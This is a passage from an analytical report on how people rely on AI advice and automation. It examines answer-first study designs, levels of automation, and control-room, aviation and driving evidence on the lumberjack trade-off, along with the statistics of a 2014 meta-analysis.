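If producing an answer protects people, it should help to have them answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested this with two well-known puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the other, the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant must decide whether to switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning.

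The analysis covered 130 people in the United Kingdom. Each puzzle had five possible answers. One group had no AI. A second could open prepared ChatGPT prompts from the start. A third first saw each puzzle without ChatGPT and had the option to answer, which they did in all but one instance. They then saw the puzzle again with the same prompts available.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Prompts opened per person |
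|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33.0% | – |
| AI from the start | 41 | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Answer first, then AI | 39 | 38.5% before AI, 66.7% after | 1.33 |

People who answered first had final scores 17.9 percentage points higher than those who had the AI from the start. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 34 points, so the true difference could be large or very small. The gap is about half a within-group standard deviation. In the answer-first group, scores improved by 0.83 standard deviations from first to final answer.

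Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that people who have already committed to an answer are more likely to notice when the AI's answer conflicts with it, and then to think more carefully. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the answer-first group opened twice as many ChatGPT prompts, and the replies were always accurate. The 41 people who had AI from the start opened only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never consulted it. Their problem was at least partly that they ignored good advice, which is nearly the opposite of accepting advice passively. The answer-first group also had a second look at each puzzle, which may also have helped.

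The experiment therefore supports answering first as a way to get people to use an accurate AI on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. It gives little support to the claim that producing an answer improves understanding, because the researchers did not measure what people understood or remembered. The experiment also included no wrong advice, and the passive view predicts that answering first helps most when the advice is wrong.

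The face-matching study did include wrong advice, and everyone in it answered before seeing the advice. On hard pairs, advice from the machine that was nearly always wrong still sharply lowered their accuracy. People still gave up their first answers when they were unsure of them. They might have done even worse without answering first, but the study had no group that skipped that step.

Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which makes them a weak test of the passive view. Answering first should keep people active, so even if the experiments found little harm, people who see the suggestion first, as they often do in ordinary use, could still be at risk.

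### Levels of automation in AI advice

Some recent authors apply the older vocabulary of automation to AI advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often automate a person's reasoning when they mean to support it. They rank designs by level of automation. At the low end, a "reflection machine" asks questions that prompt people to examine their own reasoning but offers no analysis. At a moderate level, "evaluative AI" presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one. At a high level, the AI analyses the case and selects an answer, and the person decides whether to accept it. At the maximum, the system decides by itself.

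Most AI-advice experiments would fall at the high level. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke describe the person's role at that level as supervisory, which gives someone judging two photographs the same role as the plant operator. They expect this role to reduce active thinking, because the person starts from the machine's conclusion and has to reason backwards to find what might justify it.

Holmberg and colleagues put answer-first designs at the same high level. People who answer first analyse the case themselves, but the AI still analyses it separately, and they have to make sense of its output afterwards. They may also stick too closely to their own first answer. On this account, answering first makes people active before the suggestion appears but doesn't involve them in the reasoning behind it. Holmberg and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that interventions of this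 general type can reduce overreliance on AI. But their own paper is a conceptual argument that applies the theory to AI advice without testing its predictions in an experiment.

Work on dynamic tasks offers some indirect support. In the talk to aviation specialists, Endsley said research on levels of automation showed that people performed worse when a system helped them generate a strategy, as decision support systems do, even while the automation worked. This could be because they had to reconcile their own ideas with the machine's, which they would also have to do with a single case. But people in those tasks also had to keep up with a changing screen, so they may instead have done worse because the machine's options took time to consider.

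An older and widely used scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without regard to the person. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) use this scale in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a review of 37 user studies of AI help with understanding data and making decisions. Explainable AI systems give people reasons for their outputs or show how they work. Several of the systems reviewed did all the data analysis and left people only to agree or disagree with a recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche place these at levels 4 and 5, and most of the conversational systems at level 3.

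Holmberg and colleagues emphasise how much of the reasoning the machine does, while the ten-level scale is based more on how much authority the machine has to act. A face-matching system does a complete analysis but has no authority, so it can count as highly automated in their scheme and fall below the middle of the ten-level scale. If passive processing causes the problem, the amount of reasoning the machine takes over should matter more than its authority.

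### Objections to the passive view

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports higher situation awareness when the computer took over selection. This counts against the passive view, because if people learn most about a situation by making the decisions, their awareness should have been lower.

Defenders can point to the students' heavy workload. Someone with one pair of photographs and no other task doesn't need the machine to free up time. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to one about whether people work through the evidence. Taking a decision away from people only sometimes stops them from doing that, so an experimenter who varies only who makes the choice can't assume that the people who don't choose are passive.

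Another objection is that remembering a case is of little use if the case never returns. Someone judging the thirteenth pair of faces doesn't need to remember the twelfth. Even Endsley and Kiris, when they warned in 1993 against removing pilots from decisions, were concerned about losing information that might matter later in the flight, and a series of unrelated cases has no equivalent later stage.

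The objection seems right about memory. If a patient comes back for another scan or a loan applicant asks why the bank refused, an adviser who accepted a machine's conclusion may have to start again, but the judgment is then no longer one-shot. For a case that is finished, the passive view has to rely on its claim about understanding, that people who receive a decision are less able to see that it is wrong before they accept it. The most direct evidence for this in the experiments described so far is the handful of students who misremembered the plant's readings. Their task was a changing one, and their poor recall doesn't show that they would have understood the readings better without the aid.

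Another objection is that relevant experiments are lacking. Testing the lumberjack effect requires comparing different degrees of automation, but the recommendation systems that Ziadeh and Knoche place at levels 4 and 5 barely differ in degree. When the task is to label a photograph, approving the machine's label is almost the same action as choosing it oneself. Studies at similar levels have also produced conflicting results on whether experts follow wrong recommendations, so something other than the level must explain at least part of the difference.

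This leaves the claim untested, not disproved. Comparing advice with no advice changes the degree of automation in a single large step. It would be more useful to compare an AI that presents evidence with one that recommends an answer. The 2014 meta-analysis found that harm was most likely when automation made a similar shift, from analysing information to selecting an action.

Experimenters could also test the passive view without changing the degree of automation. They could give everyone the same suggestions, some of them wrong, and have only half the participants work through the evidence before seeing each suggestion. If those participants were no better at rejecting the wrong suggestions, passive processing would be a poor explanation of why people follow bad advice on separate cases.

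## The case that laboratory trade-offs may not hold in complex work

The arguments so far assume that people supervising automation perform better in routine operation but worse when the automation fails. A third view is that this trade-off may occur only in simplified laboratory tasks, including those that change while the person watches, and may disappear when professionals do complex work they know well. If so, an AI-advice experiment that found no trade-off would not show that static tasks are an exception, because the trade-off might also be absent in a nuclear control room, where conditions change constantly.

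Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have argued that laboratory trade-offs may not hold in complex supervisory work. They were not writing about AI advice, so this report is extending their argument by applying it there.

Part of Jamieson and Skraaning's case, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that the evidence comes mostly from students. Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included anyone else, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Just one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, has an entry in their table for return-to-manual performance on the main task, and its correlation with degree of automation is zero. But the ranking method treats conditions as tied unless they differ significantly,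 so a small study can easily produce a zero. The four studies barely test whether more automation harms professionals' performance when the automation fails, so they don't refute the trade-off.

### A test in a nuclear control room

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) analyses a 2002 experiment in which eight licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Each crew worked through four scenarios. They followed the procedures by hand in one scenario and used a computerised procedure system in the other three, with a different degree of automation each time.

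Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew was supposed to close a block valve connected to the stuck one. A disturbance then brought the relief system into use, so the open valve could cool the plant too fast and drain its coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve mattered again.

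To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators after each scenario to rate how important eight plant measurements had been, then scored how well these ratings agreed with those of experts. Situation awareness on this measure improved as the degree of automation rose. The experimenters found no reliable effect on workload or on how quickly and how well crews dealt with the fault. However, operators reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation.

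*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives the statistics for the three measures that changed. The last column of the table shows the effect size, partial eta squared, which is the share of variation associated with degree of automation after removing stable differences between people. For an overall test of four conditions with these degrees of freedom, it equals 3F / (3F + 63).

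| Measure | Change as automation rose | F(3, 63) | Effect size reported | Effect size from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Rated out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse | 5.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two figures for awareness differ because the reported one comes from a separate test for a linear rise in awareness across the four conditions. When the overall test is used for all three effects, the gain in awareness is the smallest, and the two larger effects are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

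### Why complexity might matter

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more experiments of the usual kind would help. Like the sociologist Charles Perrow, they think that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. The behaviour of a complex system emerges from the interaction of its parts, so researchers can't reliably use a result from a simple task to predict what will happen in a power plant.

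One difficulty is deciding how automated a nuclear plant is. A laboratory task may have a single automated function, which the experimenter can turn up or down. In a plant, controllers regulate temperature and pressure, protections keep critical values within limits, and programs switch groups of components on and off, all at the same time.

In a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classification against records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. In one formula, they counted the automatic actions and subtracted the actions that operators had taken in place of the automation, and in another they used durations instead of counts. Suppose the automation acts twelve times in one scenario, for four minutes in total, and five times in another, for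 twenty minutes. The first scenario is more automated by count and the second by duration, so with enough formulas to choose from, the researchers could justify almost any classification.

Several airlines had similar trouble with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning cite. The airlines gave it up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not form a single scale.

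This is a good argument against ranking whole plants or cockpits by degree of automation, but a weaker one against the trade-off itself. The procedure experiment changed the degree of automation of one system and left the rest of the plant alone, so its conditions could be ranked. Crews with more automation might still do worse on average over many faults, even if nobody can predict how a particular crew will handle a particular fault.

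A control room also differs from a student laboratory in more than the complexity of the plant. The operators are experts, they work in crews whose members can check one another, and they have written procedures for much of their work. Any of these could protect them from the trade-off. If complexity alone removes the trade-off, someone comparing two photographs gets no protection, because that task is about as simple as the laboratory ones. The sceptical view therefore gives little reason to expect the trade-off to be absent from AI advice, though it does make an absence harder to interpret.

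### How well the criticisms hold

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the trade-off, which they had supported in their own meta-analysis, in a 2020 reply titled *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed a study of professionals but did not think it had tested the effect properly.

Their main complaint was that the failure, a stuck valve, was in the plant rather than in the support system. For a proper test, the procedure system should have stopped working, suggested a wrong step, or failed to alert the crew to a critical state of the relief system. An aid that assists with faults and keeps working might well help more when it is more automated, so there would be no reason to expect harm.

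The boundary is less clear in practice. Although the procedure system had not broken, it could not get past the stuck valve, so the crew lost some of its help. Nothing in the aircraft had broken before the Cali crash either. But the crew in the experiment did not have to take back a whole task from the automation and did not receive wrong advice, so the experiment measured neither return-to-manual nor wrong-advice performance. The experimenters, Jamieson and Skraaning, seem to have been unsure how to classify it, since their table from the year before listed its task-performance result under routine conditions. The criticism is right that the result does not test failed automation, but the result is still relevant to how crews handle faults in an automated plant.

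The criticism of the awareness measure is stronger. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire tested the first kind of knowledge, which overlaps with general knowledge of the plant, but recovery depends on the second. The operators also answered it at the end, after they'd had time to work out what was happening. Similarly, someone comparing faces may know that ears are worth checking and still not notice that the ears in two photographs differ.

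Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire by noting that its scores had changed with the scenario in another experiment. That shows it can detect some differences, but not that it detects whether people know the plant's current state. Even a real gain in awareness would not be unusual, since the students in Endsley and Kaber's study also understood their task better at some of the higher levels of automation.

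Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few, and a rough calculation supports them. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions at the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If higher automation delayed crews by 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the experiment would detect the delay less than a quarter of the time.

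In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their conclusion. They also added equivalent data from two more scenarios, which raised the stated power to 0.94, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, although the power figure depends on the effect size they assumed. More data of the same kind also cannot show what happens when the procedure system fails, because a stuck valve is not a failure of that system.

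It also cannot restore the surprise. Every crew met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, so by the second scenario they had reason to look for one. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study were also much harder to mislead once they had seen the aid make a mistake. The experimenters respond that the remedy was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. This addresses the concern that the task had become too easy, but crews can be less surprised by a problem even if they have not learned to solve it.

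The lack of a measure of routine performance is harder to defend, because the trade-off is between better routine performance and worse performance when something goes wrong. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether the higher degrees of automation took over enough of the work to help. If they didn't improve routine performance, there is little reason to expect them to have made performance worse when something went wrong.

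An earlier experiment, in a simulator at the French electricity company EDF, measured both routine and failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, F(2, 10) = 6.80, but had no effect on performance in failure, situation awareness or workload. This result best fits the sceptical view. However, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and did not have to use the procedure system. The degrees of freedom are consistent with only six participants, each working under three conditions. The later experiment used realistic crews but did not measure routine performance.

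The last dispute is over the operators' ratings, which Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with being out of the loop. The effects were large, and individual ratings gave more statistical power than eight crew scores could. But the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system, or found the work harder and made up for it with effort. Ratings can also fail to reflect a large difference in performance, as they did in the face-matching study. The control-room ratings are therefore good evidence that higher automation changed the operators' experience, but weak evidence that it made them worse at handling faults.

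The experiment gives reason to doubt that higher automation always causes a large loss among professionals, but it does not show that they avoid the trade-off.

Other control-room research is inconclusive. In a 2009 simulator study that Jamieson and Skraaning describe, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the results for unusually poor awareness or performance and had experts examine those cases. They classed 17 cases as probably out of the loop and 127 as in the loop. After examining the 17 more closely, they concluded that the expected losses had not occurred. The level of automation was demanding, but the study did not include a less automated condition for comparison.

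Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared three levels of automation for the procedures that guide operators through a nuclear emergency. Higher automation improved performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness. The effect on awareness is the opposite of the 2002 result for a similar kind of aid. It fits the trade-off, although lower awareness does not necessarily mean that operators recover worse from failure.

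### A second check on the road

Driving is another test of whether laboratory findings hold elsewhere, because ordinary people now supervise automation on public roads. A partially automated car can steer and control its speed in some conditions, while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partial automation with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

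Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone, while the automation was on. They left out studies that offered a side task only during automated driving, so the increase is not just a result of giving those drivers more to do.

The workload result does not match the lumberjack effect, which predicts that more automation makes routine work easier. But the result is an average across studies in which some researchers found that automation lowered workload, others found no change, and one group found that supervising the car for a long time raised it. The average also combines different measures, including questionnaires, heart rate, brain activity and reaction times to a simple signal, which need not change together.

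The increase in looking away fits the trade-off better. A driver who looks at a phone has older information about the road, just like an operator who has not checked a gauge for several minutes. The meta-analysis therefore supports one step in the proposed mechanism outside the laboratory. It cannot show the final step, that these drivers recovered worse when the automation failed, because Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that looked only at takeovers.

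That step may not apply to separate judgments, where the evidence stays the same while someone looks at a phone. The driving result would matter for AI advice if people used the time the advice saved to pay less attention to the case, but the experiments in the meta-analysis were not designed to test that.

### What a fair test of AI advice needs

The criticisms of the control-room study also apply to experiments on AI advice. If an experiment finds that a more automated AI adviser does no extra harm, a reader would want to know whether the adviser ever failed, by giving wrong suggestions or by stopping altogether, before concluding that the trade-off is absent. A blurred photograph makes the case harder but is not a failure of the adviser, just as a stuck valve is not a failure of the procedure system.

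The researcher would also need to show that the adviser helped when it was right, and to measure what people noticed in the case they were judging. Asking which features of a face usually matter would repeat the weakness of the control-room questionnaire. Manzey and colleagues did better by stopping the simulation and asking students what the readings had shown. Ratings of the adviser are also worth collecting, but they cannot replace either measure.

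The face-matching study meets some of these conditions because it included both accurate and inaccurate machines, but the researchers did not test what people had noticed in the photographs.

Enough failures are especially hard to collect when the adviser is accurate. Twenty people who each judge 30 pairs make 600 judgments, but an adviser that is right 95% of the time is wrong on only 30 of them. If people got half of those 30 right, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 18 percentage points either side, even if the judgments were independent. An experimenter can make the adviser wrong more often, but then failure is no longer rare, and people may learn to expect it.

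Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so the results may not hold for radiologists or border officers. Jamieson and Skraaning raise the same doubt about applying results from students to plant operators. Expertise could reduce the harm from wrong advice, but it might make no difference if experts check less carefully once they trust a system.

Even a well-designed experiment that found no trade-off would show only that the trade-off was absent for that task and those participants. To attribute this to the static evidence, a researcher would also have to find the trade-off in a version of the task in which the evidence changed over time, with similar participants and the same kind of AI.

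## What counts as a failure in each setting

The dispute over the control-room experiment was partly about whether a stuck valve counts as a failure of the automation. Experiments on AI advice raise a similar problem, because an AI that gives a wrong answer has not failed in the same way as one that stops working. People usually know when the AI has stopped and they have to do the job alone, but they get no such signal when its answer is wrong, so they have to notice the mistake first.

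The same people can do well in one situation and badly in the other. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, many students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, but the same groups could still diagnose faults once the aid was gone.

The 2014 meta-analysis is the main statistical evidence for the lumberjack effect, so its relevance to AI advice depends on which kind of failure it measured.

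### How the meta-analysis combined its experiments

The analysts searched for experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. Few reported effect sizes, so the usual method of averaging them would have meant dropping many of the experiments. The analysts instead ranked the conditions on each measure, treating two as tied unless they differed significantly (p < 0.05).

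Kendall's τ compares the ranking by degree of automation, in which manual work comes lowest, with the ranking on the measure. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment. If there are N pairs, of which C fall in the same order on both rankings, D fall in opposite orders and T tie on the measure, then

τ = (C − D) / √(N(N − T)).

For example, Manzey and colleagues' experiment compared routine performance in four conditions, which makes six pairs. Performance was best with the most automated aid, worst with manual work, and tied for the two simpler aids, so τ = 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. Return-to-manual performance applies only to the three groups that had an aid, which makes three pairs. The group with the most automated aid did worse than the other two, which tied, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2) = −0.82. Both results match the published values.

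The second figure looks like a strong effect despite the weak evidence behind it, because τ ignores the size of the differences. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference gives a τ of exactly 1 or −1.

Finally, the analysts averaged τ across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they expected. They gave every experiment equal weight, regardless of size.

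### What the meta-analysis found

The table gives the averages and the number of experiments with a positive, zero or negative τ. A negative τ for workload means people found the work easier as automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Positive / zero / negative | Published one-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | 0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 | < 0.001 |
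| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −0.34 | 2 / 2 / 5 | 0.03 |
| Routine performance, second task | 8 | 0.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 | 0.04 |
| Return-to-manual performance, second task | 3 | 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 | – |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine operation is the best supported of these results, and the cost after a breakdown is less certain. One of the two positive values is only 0.025, and a two-tailed test of the average would give p = 0.06. A one-tailed test is defensible because the analysts had predicted the direction, but nine experiments with such varied results aren't enough to establish the cost.

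The workload result is weaker than reported. With 12 experiments, the published t value of −1.28 gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11, roughly twice the printed figure. The average also hides disagreement between experiments, since workload rose steeply with automation in two of them (τ = 0.80 and 0.91).

Comparing routine and return-to-manual performance within the same experiment gives better evidence for the trade-off. Eight experiments have a value for both. In seven, degree of automation had a more favourable relation to routine performance than to return-to-manual performance, and in the eighth both values were zero. But an experiment can fit this pattern even if automation helped in routine operation and did no harm afterwards. Only four of the eight show the full trade-off, with a positive value for routine performance and a negative one for return-to-manual performance.

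People who get AI advice usually have a single task, so single-task experiments bear directly on their situation. Four of the 18 experiments had a single task, and three of those measured return-to-manual performance. Their average τ is −0.41, compared with −0.30 for the six experiments with several tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* ties complacency to having several tasks at once, so the single-task experiments might have been expected to show little harm. There are far too few experiments to show that one task is worse than several, but the results make it hard to argue that people with one task are safe, at least after a breakdown.

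### Which measures have a counterpart

Each measure in the meta-analysis has a different relation to what researchers record when people judge separate cases with an AI's help.

| Measure in the older experiments | Nearest counterpart for separate cases |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | Accuracy on cases where the suggestion is right |
| Return-to-manual performance | Accuracy on new cases after the suggestions stop |
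| Performance on a second task | None, unless the experimenter adds a task |
| Workload | The same questionnaires |
| Situation awareness, measured by questions | Questions about what the case contained, asked once it is off the screen |
| Errors from following wrong advice | Accuracy on cases where the suggestion is wrong |

The measure of routine performance carries over fairly easily to AI-advised classification, because some of the older experiments already defined it as the accuracy of decisions made with an aid. The main risk is that studies of AI advice often report accuracy over all cases, including those where the AI was wrong. That figure combines routine and failure performance, so it can't be used to measure either one separately.

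The important gap is that experiments on AI advice usually don't measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task after automation stops working. The meta-analysis included only complete breakdowns after a period of reliable support, and no such breakdown occurs in an experiment that shows a suggestion with every case. Some researchers do withdraw AI help and test people without it, but they more often measure failure by what happens when the suggestion is wrong.

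The breakdown measures also differ from each other. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, the value of −0.84 reflects slower decisions. In the life-support experiment, the measure is how many seconds oxygen stayed outside its target range. Neither converts into a percentage of correct answers.

Missing advice, which Wickens and colleagues studied separately from incorrect advice, is harder to classify. Suppose an AI that marks suspicious areas on a scan leaves a tumour unmarked. The doctor may take the absence of a mark to mean that the area is healthy. The AI is still working, so this counts as wrong advice, although on the screen it looks the same as no advice.

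The lumberjack effect is often described loosely enough to cover wrong suggestions as well as breakdowns. In a 2021 talk, Wickens described it as automation helping when it is correct and hurting when it fails, a wording he took from 2016 work with Angelia Sebok. An AI that labels two strangers as the same person fits that description. But the average of −0.34 comes only from breakdowns, so it does not estimate the harm done by wrong suggestions.

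### Following bad advice as a sign of lost awareness

Wrong advice did enter the meta-analysis through its measures of situation awareness. The analysts counted both direct and indirect evidence. Direct evidence came from asking people about the situation, for example while a simulation was frozen. Indirect evidence came from errors, including cases where people followed incorrect advice or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged. The analysts reasoned that people who made these errors had not realised that the automation was mistaken.

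The life-support experiment seems to have entered the awareness average through students' errors when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues did not question students about the plant in that experiment, but its published τ for situation awareness is −0.71. The error counts would produce the same value. Six of the 14 students with the simplest aid followed the wrong diagnosis, as did 7 of 14 with the intermediate aid and 5 of 14 with the most automated one, and these differences were not significant. Only one of the 14 students working by hand got the same fault wrong. If manual work ranks first and the three aids tie, three of the six pairs of conditions fall in opposite orders and three tie, so τ = −3/√(6 × 3) = −0.71.

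The whole correlation therefore comes from comparing an aid with no aid. Many experiments on AI advice make the same comparison and use the same measure of failure. The meta-analysis's finding of less awareness under automation agrees with the finding that people follow wrong AI suggestions, partly because the analysts had already classed following wrong advice as a loss of awareness.

Removing the experiment weakens the average τ for awareness from −0.29 to −0.25 and raises the one-tailed p from about 0.05 to about 0.09. Most of the negative average remains, because the other strongly negative values come from other experiments. But the result was already borderline, and one coding decision is enough to make it non-significant.

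The coding was also uneven. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, found that pilots did worse with inaccurate advice than with none. Manzey and colleagues attribute this mainly to pilots following the advice when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This is the same kind of error as accepting a false diagnosis of the plant. However, the meta-analysis includes only a routine value for the experiment. Counting the pilots' errors would have made the awareness average depend even more on wrong advice, and would probably have made it more negative.

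Following bad advice does not always show a lack of awareness. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment it usually did, but one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The error alone would not have been enough to distinguish that student from the others. Someone comparing faces may likewise see that the ears differ but give this too little weight, and answer yes because they think the machine is probably right.

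### The step from analysis to choosing

The most quoted result of the meta-analysis concerns what happens when automation selects an action as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared conditions with and without action selection, the reported average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, a much sharper trade-off than in the full set. The analysts suggested the generation effect as the reason.

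This would matter a good deal for AI advice, because an AI that recommends an answer is on the far side of the line. But the figure of −0.90 rests on very little. Of the six experiments, only two have a published value for return-to-manual performance. One is the life-support experiment, at −0.82. The other is by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, at −1. Their average is −0.91, which agrees with the reported figure apart from rounding. (The six routine values average 0.74, not 0.68, and the article does not explain the difference.)

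The two experiments came from the same laboratory in Berlin and share all three authors, so they are not fully independent. Reichenbach and colleagues also studied whether an operator's functional state, in this case sleep loss, changes the effects of an aid, so their result may not apply to rested people.

The life-support experiment is also poor evidence that the loss begins when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. It tested an aid for each of those stages, but the loss appeared only with a third aid, which also carried out the actions. This suggests that the loss occurs when people stop carrying out actions rather than when they stop choosing them. If so, reading an AI's recommendation and then entering an answer should not cause the loss, because the person still acts.

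Without these two experiments, the evidence for any return-to-manual cost is weaker too. The other seven average a τ of −0.17, with a one-tailed p of about 0.14.

The remaining four experiments contributed nothing on return to manual work. One, by Cummings and Mitchell (2007), concerned the control of several unmanned aircraft. The other three tested decision aids, and they are the ones that look most like AI advice:

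| Experiment | τ for routine performance | τ for return-to-manual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | 0.71 | No data |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | 1.00 | No data |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | 0.84 | No data |

All three experiments examined the choice named in the title of Crocoll and Coury's paper, *Status or Recommendation*. A status aid describes the situation and leaves the decision to the person, while a recommendation aid gives an action to take. Sarter and Schroeder gave each kind of aid to nine pilots, used nine more as a baseline group, and had every pilot fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. The status display showed pilots information about the icing, including whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, which call for different responses. The command display also showed them how to respond.

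Both displays improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, performance fell below the baseline, and it fell furthest with the command display and in icing conditions the pilots had not met before. This is a lumberjack pattern, in which a higher degree of automation leads to a larger drop when it fails, and the step from analysis to selection did matter here. Because the failure was wrong advice, the experiment supports a claim about recommendations that the figure of −0.90 cannot support.

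Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found something similar with military command decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the experiment compared one aid that organised information with three that gave increasing support for the decision itself. Accurate aids improved decisions, but inaccurate aids made them worse than decisions made without an aid, most of all when the aid recommended a single best choice.

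The life-support experiment found no such effect of the degree of automation on how often participants followed wrong advice. With 14 students per aid, it could easily have missed one, although the group with the most automated aid followed the wrong diagnosis least often. The task may also matter. In two earlier experiments with a similar life-support simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so this rate can vary widely even within the same kind of task.

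Sarter and Schroeder's pilots were flying through changing conditions, and their aid gave wrong advice without breaking down. So the type of failure is separate from whether the situation changes. Comparing a dead autopilot with a wrong face match varies both at once. A fairer comparison would be between the icing and face-matching experiments, since both compared people who got wrong advice with a group that got none. The settings then look more alike, because in both, bad advice could leave people worse off than no advice.

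### A lumberjack pattern from reliance alone

People who follow a fallible adviser do better when its advice is right and worse when it is wrong. This produces a lumberjack pattern even if nobody loses awareness or skill, so the resemblance does not show that the same thing happened to the pilots and the people comparing faces.

Suppose people would classify 75% of cases correctly on their own, and the AI is right on 90%. With probability f, a person follows the suggestion without thinking about the case. Otherwise the person judges the case exactly as they would have done alone. This is the earlier model of passive processing with the AI's accuracy added, so that it also gives performance over all cases. Accuracy is

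- f + 0.75(1 − f) when the advice is right,
- 0.75(1 − f) when the advice is wrong,
- 0.9f + 0.75(1 − f) overall.

| Share followed unthinkingly (f) | Right advice | Wrong advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

If an AI that only presents evidence leads to f = 0.2 and one that recommends an answer leads to f = 0.6, people using the second will do better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. With enough participants for both differences to reach significance, the ranking method would give τ = 1 for routine performance and τ = −1 for failure. This would happen without any decay in awareness, because participants would still be as good as ever at the cases they judge themselves.

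The size of the drop in accuracy is also a poor guide to how much people have lost. Moving from f = 0.2 to f = 0.6 raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 30 when the advice is wrong, because people who start at 75% have three times as much to lose as to gain. Experts who start at 95% would gain 2 points and lose 38. Their accuracy on wrong advice would drop more than that of novices, even though both groups followed the AI equally often.

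A large fall also doesn't mean that people were unwise to follow the AI. Their overall accuracy rises from 78% to 84%, because the AI is more accurate than they are and is rarely wrong. The experts are more accurate than the AI, so following it would lower their overall accuracy from 94% to 92%.

A real loss of ability would lower accuracy on both right and wrong advice, whereas reliance alone raises accuracy on right advice and lowers it on wrong advice. Suppose that working with the AI made people less attentive, so that they got only 65% right on the cases they judged for themselves. With f = 0.2, they would score 72% on right advice and 52% on wrong advice, both 8 points lower than under reliance alone.

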